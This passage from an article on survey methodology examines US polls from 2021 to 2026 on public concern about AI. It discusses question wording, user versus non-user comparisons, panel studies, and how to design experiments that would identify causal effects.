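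Nearly two-fifths of the 2021 under-30 group had turned 30 by June 2026, and people who were still at school in 2021 had replaced them. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from individuals becoming more worried.

Pew also changed its wording after the first survey, which had described AI as computer programs "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do". Concern rose by only one point between the first two surveys, so the new wording probably made little difference, unless it offset a real change in concern.

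Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. The figures for never using AI are less comparable because Quinnipiac changed some of the other activities it listed.

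Much of the rise may have come from people who had no opinion in 2025, rather than from optimists who tried AI and disliked it. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell by only four, from 38% to 34%.

Negative opinion of AI has fallen and risen again since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that the share of registered voters who called AI programs like ChatGPT bad for America fell from 34% in June 2023 to 28% in July 2025, then rose to 40% by December. Quinnipiac's series began in spring 2025, when opinion in the other two was unusually favourable, so its 11-point rise may partly be a return to an earlier level.

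### What a middle answer hides

The economist Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the available answers:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Positive | Equal or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: concerned or excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
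| Gallup, May: harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg, June–July: effect on the US | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac, March: harm or good in daily life | 55% | 34% | not offered |
| Ipsos, October: bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | not offered |

Comparing Gallup with Ipsos gives a rough idea of what people in the middle think. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and its negative share was 18 points higher than Gallup's and its positive share 33 points higher. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, about two-thirds of Gallup's middle group would choose "good" when they had to take a side. So Pew's ratio of more than five to one doesn't mean pessimists outnumber everyone else by that much.

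Asking people directly whether they are optimistic or pessimistic gives an intermediate result. In May 2026, 51% of Americans told the pollster YouGov that they were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, and 25% said they were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

### After the incidents of summer 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. This was two points lower than in March, a change well within the usual margin of error.

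The incidents may still have had an effect, since someone could become much more worried about rogue agents without expecting them to interfere with her own day. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but the release gives no earlier figure for comparison. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

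In February and March 2026, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about a technology causing the end of the human race. The apparent rise from that figure to Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of a large change in views, because the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end humanity, and Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten it. YouGov also recruits people who have signed up to take surveys online, while Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers.

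Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if even a tiny risk counts, but people's concern doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on 24–28 September in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. "Too quickly" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a similar YouGov (2026) poll in late May and early June, the gap was five points, 71% to 66%. The parties may have moved apart over the summer, but the two pollsters use different samples and questions, so one of them would have to repeat its poll to confirm this.

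According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. The parties were level by 2025, and in June 2026 the share was 56% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans. Party politics is a more likely reason for this reversal than anything people learned by using chatbots, although the polls can't prove it.

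### Social media, society and one's own life

In the same survey of February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the effects of several technologies on society and on their own lives:

| | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, on society | 26% | 53% |
| Social media, on own life | 35% | 30% |
| AI, on society | 29% | 43% |
| AI, on own life | 30% | 26% |

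People rated both technologies as bad for society on balance and slightly good for themselves. But 77% said computers had been good for society and 65% said the same of the internet, so they weren't simply hostile to technology in general.

53% of Americans say social media has harmed society and 30% say it has harmed them, so at least 23% think it has harmed society but not them. Those people must be relying on something other than its effect on their own lives, such as what they see happening to their children or what they read in the news. A researcher who wants to know whether social media made people wary of AI therefore has to ask about both kinds of harm.

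The similar ratings don't show that one opinion caused the other, or even that the same people hold both. Since 53% and 43% add up to less than 100%, it is possible, though very unlikely, that nobody rated both technologies as bad for society. The published totals can't show how large the overlap is. Even a large overlap could come from a general distrust of technology companies that people had before they used either technology.

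Other polls also find that people rate AI better for themselves than for society. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called it bad for society and 49% bad for them personally. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that half of voters thought AI was good in day-to-day life and 37% thought it was good for society. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American.

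Part of the gap may reflect a difference between the effects of AI people have seen so far and those they expect. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* found that, among people who expect AI to reshape their future, 43% expected mostly negative changes and 25% mostly positive ones. The net balance of positive over negative was 14 points worse than for changes people had already noticed. If most of the harm people fear is still to come, a good experience so far doesn't contradict their fear.

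A survey that recorded only how often people use AI would not show whether their experiences were good or bad, and one person can have both. Mariah Arlt, a 33-year-old from Missouri, told The Washington Post that AI had helped her through a legal dispute over housing, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. But she had also mistaken some AI-generated videos for real ones, and felt deceived. She doesn't want her two children to use AI as a substitute for human contact.

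### Losing work and fearing it

More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew's figure for the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Comparing age groups suggests a link with general concern:

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
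| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |

Concern grew more in age groups whose expectation of job losses grew more. This fits the idea that fear of job losses drives opinions of AI, but it is weak evidence. There are only four groups, and the young people who began to expect job losses may not be the ones who became concerned. Bad news about AI could also have increased both concern and the expectation of job losses.

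Expecting job losses in general also differs from fearing for one's own job. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 24% in 2023 and 21% in 2025. None of these questions identifies people who have lost work to AI.

CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that their greater familiarity with AI might be the reason. It didn't test this explanation, and other polls make it doubtful. In Gallup's polling, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, although familiarity with AI had increased in every age group. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Gen Z as the generation most pessimistic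 about jobs.

### Users and non-users

Several studies have compared people who use AI with people who don't. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 US adults in August 2023. They found practically no relationship between using tools such as ChatGPT and worrying that AI would spread misinformation during the 2024 election, although they had expected users to be less worried. Users' odds of being concerned were 1.04 times those of non-users, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.28.

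How often people followed news about AI mattered more. Each step up the seven-step scale of frequency multiplied the odds of concern by 1.28, so if 80% of people at one step were concerned, about 84% would be at the next.

But worried people may follow the news more closely, so news isn't necessarily the cause. Yan and colleagues also counted people who weren't sure as unconcerned. The unsure made up 7.1% of the sample and over two-fifths of the unconcerned category. People who follow the news are more likely to have an opinion, so this grouping alone could produce part of the link between news and worry.

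The survey also suggests that personal use wasn't the main reason for the 14-point rise in Pew's series that summer. Only about 34% of respondents had ever used one of the tools. If users alone accounted for the rise, about four in ten of them would have had to become more concerned than excited.

Newer surveys do find a difference between users and non-users. In the April 2026 round of Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, 46% of weekly AI users and 55% of people who had never used AI feared that it would harm the political process, according to Gazzetta's Greek article *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. As the article notes, this correlation doesn't show that familiarity reduces fear. Palm and colleagues also list earlier chatbot use among the main factors associated with Americans' concerns about AI.

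The size of the difference between heavy users' and non-users' views of AI depends on the subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of each group that expects AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all.

| Negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
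|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users viewed AI much more favorably overall, but they were just as pessimistic as other people about jobs and privacy. They may be weighing the same harms against larger benefits. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 42% of chatbot users said AI had improved their critical thinking, while 8% said it had made it worse. Yet 69% of all adults, most of whom use chatbots, thought AI would weaken human relationships.

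Differences in work and income can also distort the comparison. In Annenberg's spring survey, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But 43% of the non-users weren't working, compared with 26% of the heavy users. Among people with jobs, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried. That difference is too small to mean much in a sample with fewer than 200 non-users.

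Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 60% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those below $50,000 expected more harm. If richer people use AI more, use will appear to improve opinions even if it has no effect.

### When everyone's average rises for different reasons

Suppose a pollster surveys the public twice, and the share who use AI doubles between the two surveys:

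| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI | 30% | 60% |
| Concerned among users | 40% | 50% |
| Concerned among non-users | 60% | 70% |
| Concerned in total | 54% | 58% |

Total concern is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54% in the first survey and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% in the second. Use and concern both rose, but that doesn't show that use makes people worry. Nor does the second survey show that use reassures people, even though concern is 20 points lower among users than non-users.

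Concern rose by ten points among both users and non-users, but by only four points overall, because many people became users, who were less concerned. If the share of users had stayed at 30%, overall concern would have reached 64%.

Three different histories would produce exactly these results. In the first, news makes everyone ten points more concerned, but starting to use AI lowers concern by 20 points. In the second, use has no effect, news adds four points for everyone, and the people who start using AI were less worried than other non-users to begin with. In the third, news has no effect, and some people become concerned because they start using AI. This is how many of 1,000 people would be concerned before and after:

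| | Use reassures | Use has no effect | Use worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who used AI both times | 120 → 150 | 120 → 132 | 120 → 120 |
| 300 who started using it | 180 → 150 | 156 → 168 | 140 → 180 |
| 400 who never used it | 240 → 280 | 264 → 280 | 280 → 280 |
| All 1,000 | 540 → 580 | 540 → 580 | 540 → 580 |

Researchers can distinguish these histories with a panel study, in which they question the same people several times, but not with two separate samples, which don't identify the 300 people who started using AI. The panel study would show that concern among these new users fell by ten points in the first history, rose by four in the second and by 13 in the third.

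### Asking the same people again

The Annenberg survey was a panel study. It questioned 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026, so it can compare each person's two answers:

| Change in share who | Comparing the full samples | Comparing the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
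| Think government has regulated AI too little | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |

The 95% intervals, in brackets, are about a quarter narrower when the same people are compared over time. This removes the lasting differences between people, which otherwise make the change harder to detect.

Opposition to local data centres rose sharply, while opinion about AI's effect on the country hardly changed. People can turn against one consequence of a technology without changing their overall view of it.

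Individual answers also moved in both directions, even though the average was stable. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the US was 0.64, well below the 1 we would see if everyone had kept the same relative position. Some people changed their minds, and others may have answered carelessly or wavered between neighbouring options. A third round of questions would help to tell these apart, because real changes are more likely to last than random errors.

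People moving between groups may explain some of the apparent divergence between non-users and heavy users of AI, because Annenberg sorted people into groups again in each round. The share who expected a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults. If about four-fifths of the extra five percentage points were people with a negative view who had stopped using AI, they could account for the entire rise among non-users, even if nobody had changed their mind.

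Annenberg has the data to check this, because 1,237 people reported their use of AI both times. Comparing people who stopped, started and continued using AI would be much more informative than comparing the re-formed groups.

### Separating experience from its rivals

Even a panel study wouldn't prove that using AI changed people's views. Someone may start using it because she gets a better job, and the job may also make her more hopeful. Researchers therefore have to rule out several other explanations:

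| Possible explanation | How to separate it from experience | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Age | follow people by year of birth | each generation also lives through different events |
| Politics | record party at the start, then compare changes within each party | people in the same party may follow different politicians |
| News | measure news and use separately, or vary one of them at random | people choose most of their own news |
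| Question order | ask a random half about use first and the others about concern first | the survey itself may make people think about AI |

The wording and order of questions can influence poll results, as Fox News (2026) warns in its polling notes. Pew already reverses the order of "excited" and "concerned" for some respondents. If a survey asks people how AI has helped them just before asking how worried they are, AI users may sound less worried simply because they have been thinking about the benefits.

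The most reliable way to measure how using AI changes people's views is to give them access at random. Suppose a researcher offers a random half of a sample a free subscription to a chatbot. Afterwards, 60% of that half use AI and 51% are concerned about it. In the other half, 30% use AI and 54% are concerned. If the offer affects views only by getting people to use AI, the three-point difference comes from the 30% who use it only because of the offer, and use has lowered concern among them by about ten percentage points (3 ÷ 0.3). That assumption would fail if, for example, the offer came with a leaflet praising the chatbot.

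Such an experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point difference. Asking everyone about their concern beforehand could reduce this to about 5,100, if their answers were as stable as those in Annenberg's panel. The experiment would measure the effect of a few months' use on people who respond to free offers, which might differ from the effect of years of use at work.

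In a natural experiment, an event changes some people's experience for reasons unrelated to their opinions. For example, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. A researcher could have compared changes in opinion in Italy and in neighbouring countries. But the ban was also news about the dangers of AI, so it would have been difficult to separate the effect of losing the chatbot from the effect of hearing why it was withdrawn.

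Natural experiments on jobs may be easier to find. If a company introduces AI in some offices a year before others because their software contracts expire at different times, researchers can survey workers in all the offices before and after the first ones get it. They should analyse people who lose their jobs separately from people who only fear losing them. They should also keep contacting workers who leave, because otherwise the survey will gradually lose the people with the worst experiences.

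Researchers can estimate an incident's effect by comparing people interviewed before it with people interviewed after it. Annenberg questioned half of its summer sample, about 660 people, on 16–28 June and the other half on 7–19 July. If a widely reported incident had happened between those dates, the two halves could have been compared in this way, but only a difference of at least about seven points would have been distinguishable from chance. Other news from around the same time could also have caused such a difference.

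Social media is the hardest to study, because nearly everyone has lived with it for years. Facebook opened to some American colleges earlier than others, but a difference of a year or two in the mid-2000s probably has little effect on what people think of AI today. Researchers could ask people whether social media changed their view of AI. Their answers would suggest good ideas to test, but someone who already distrusts AI may mention social media because it makes a convenient argument.

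These surveys provide no causal evidence for any of the four kinds of experience. YouGov asked about social media and AI but not whether one affected opinions of the other. The comparisons of users and non-users show only correlations, and the surveys that asked about jobs didn't follow people who lost theirs. Quinnipiac polled before and after the summer's incidents but had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the incidents.

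The trend questions also don't cover extinction. A translator who loses her work to AI may give more negative answers to both Pew and Quinnipiac while still putting the risk of extinction at 1%.
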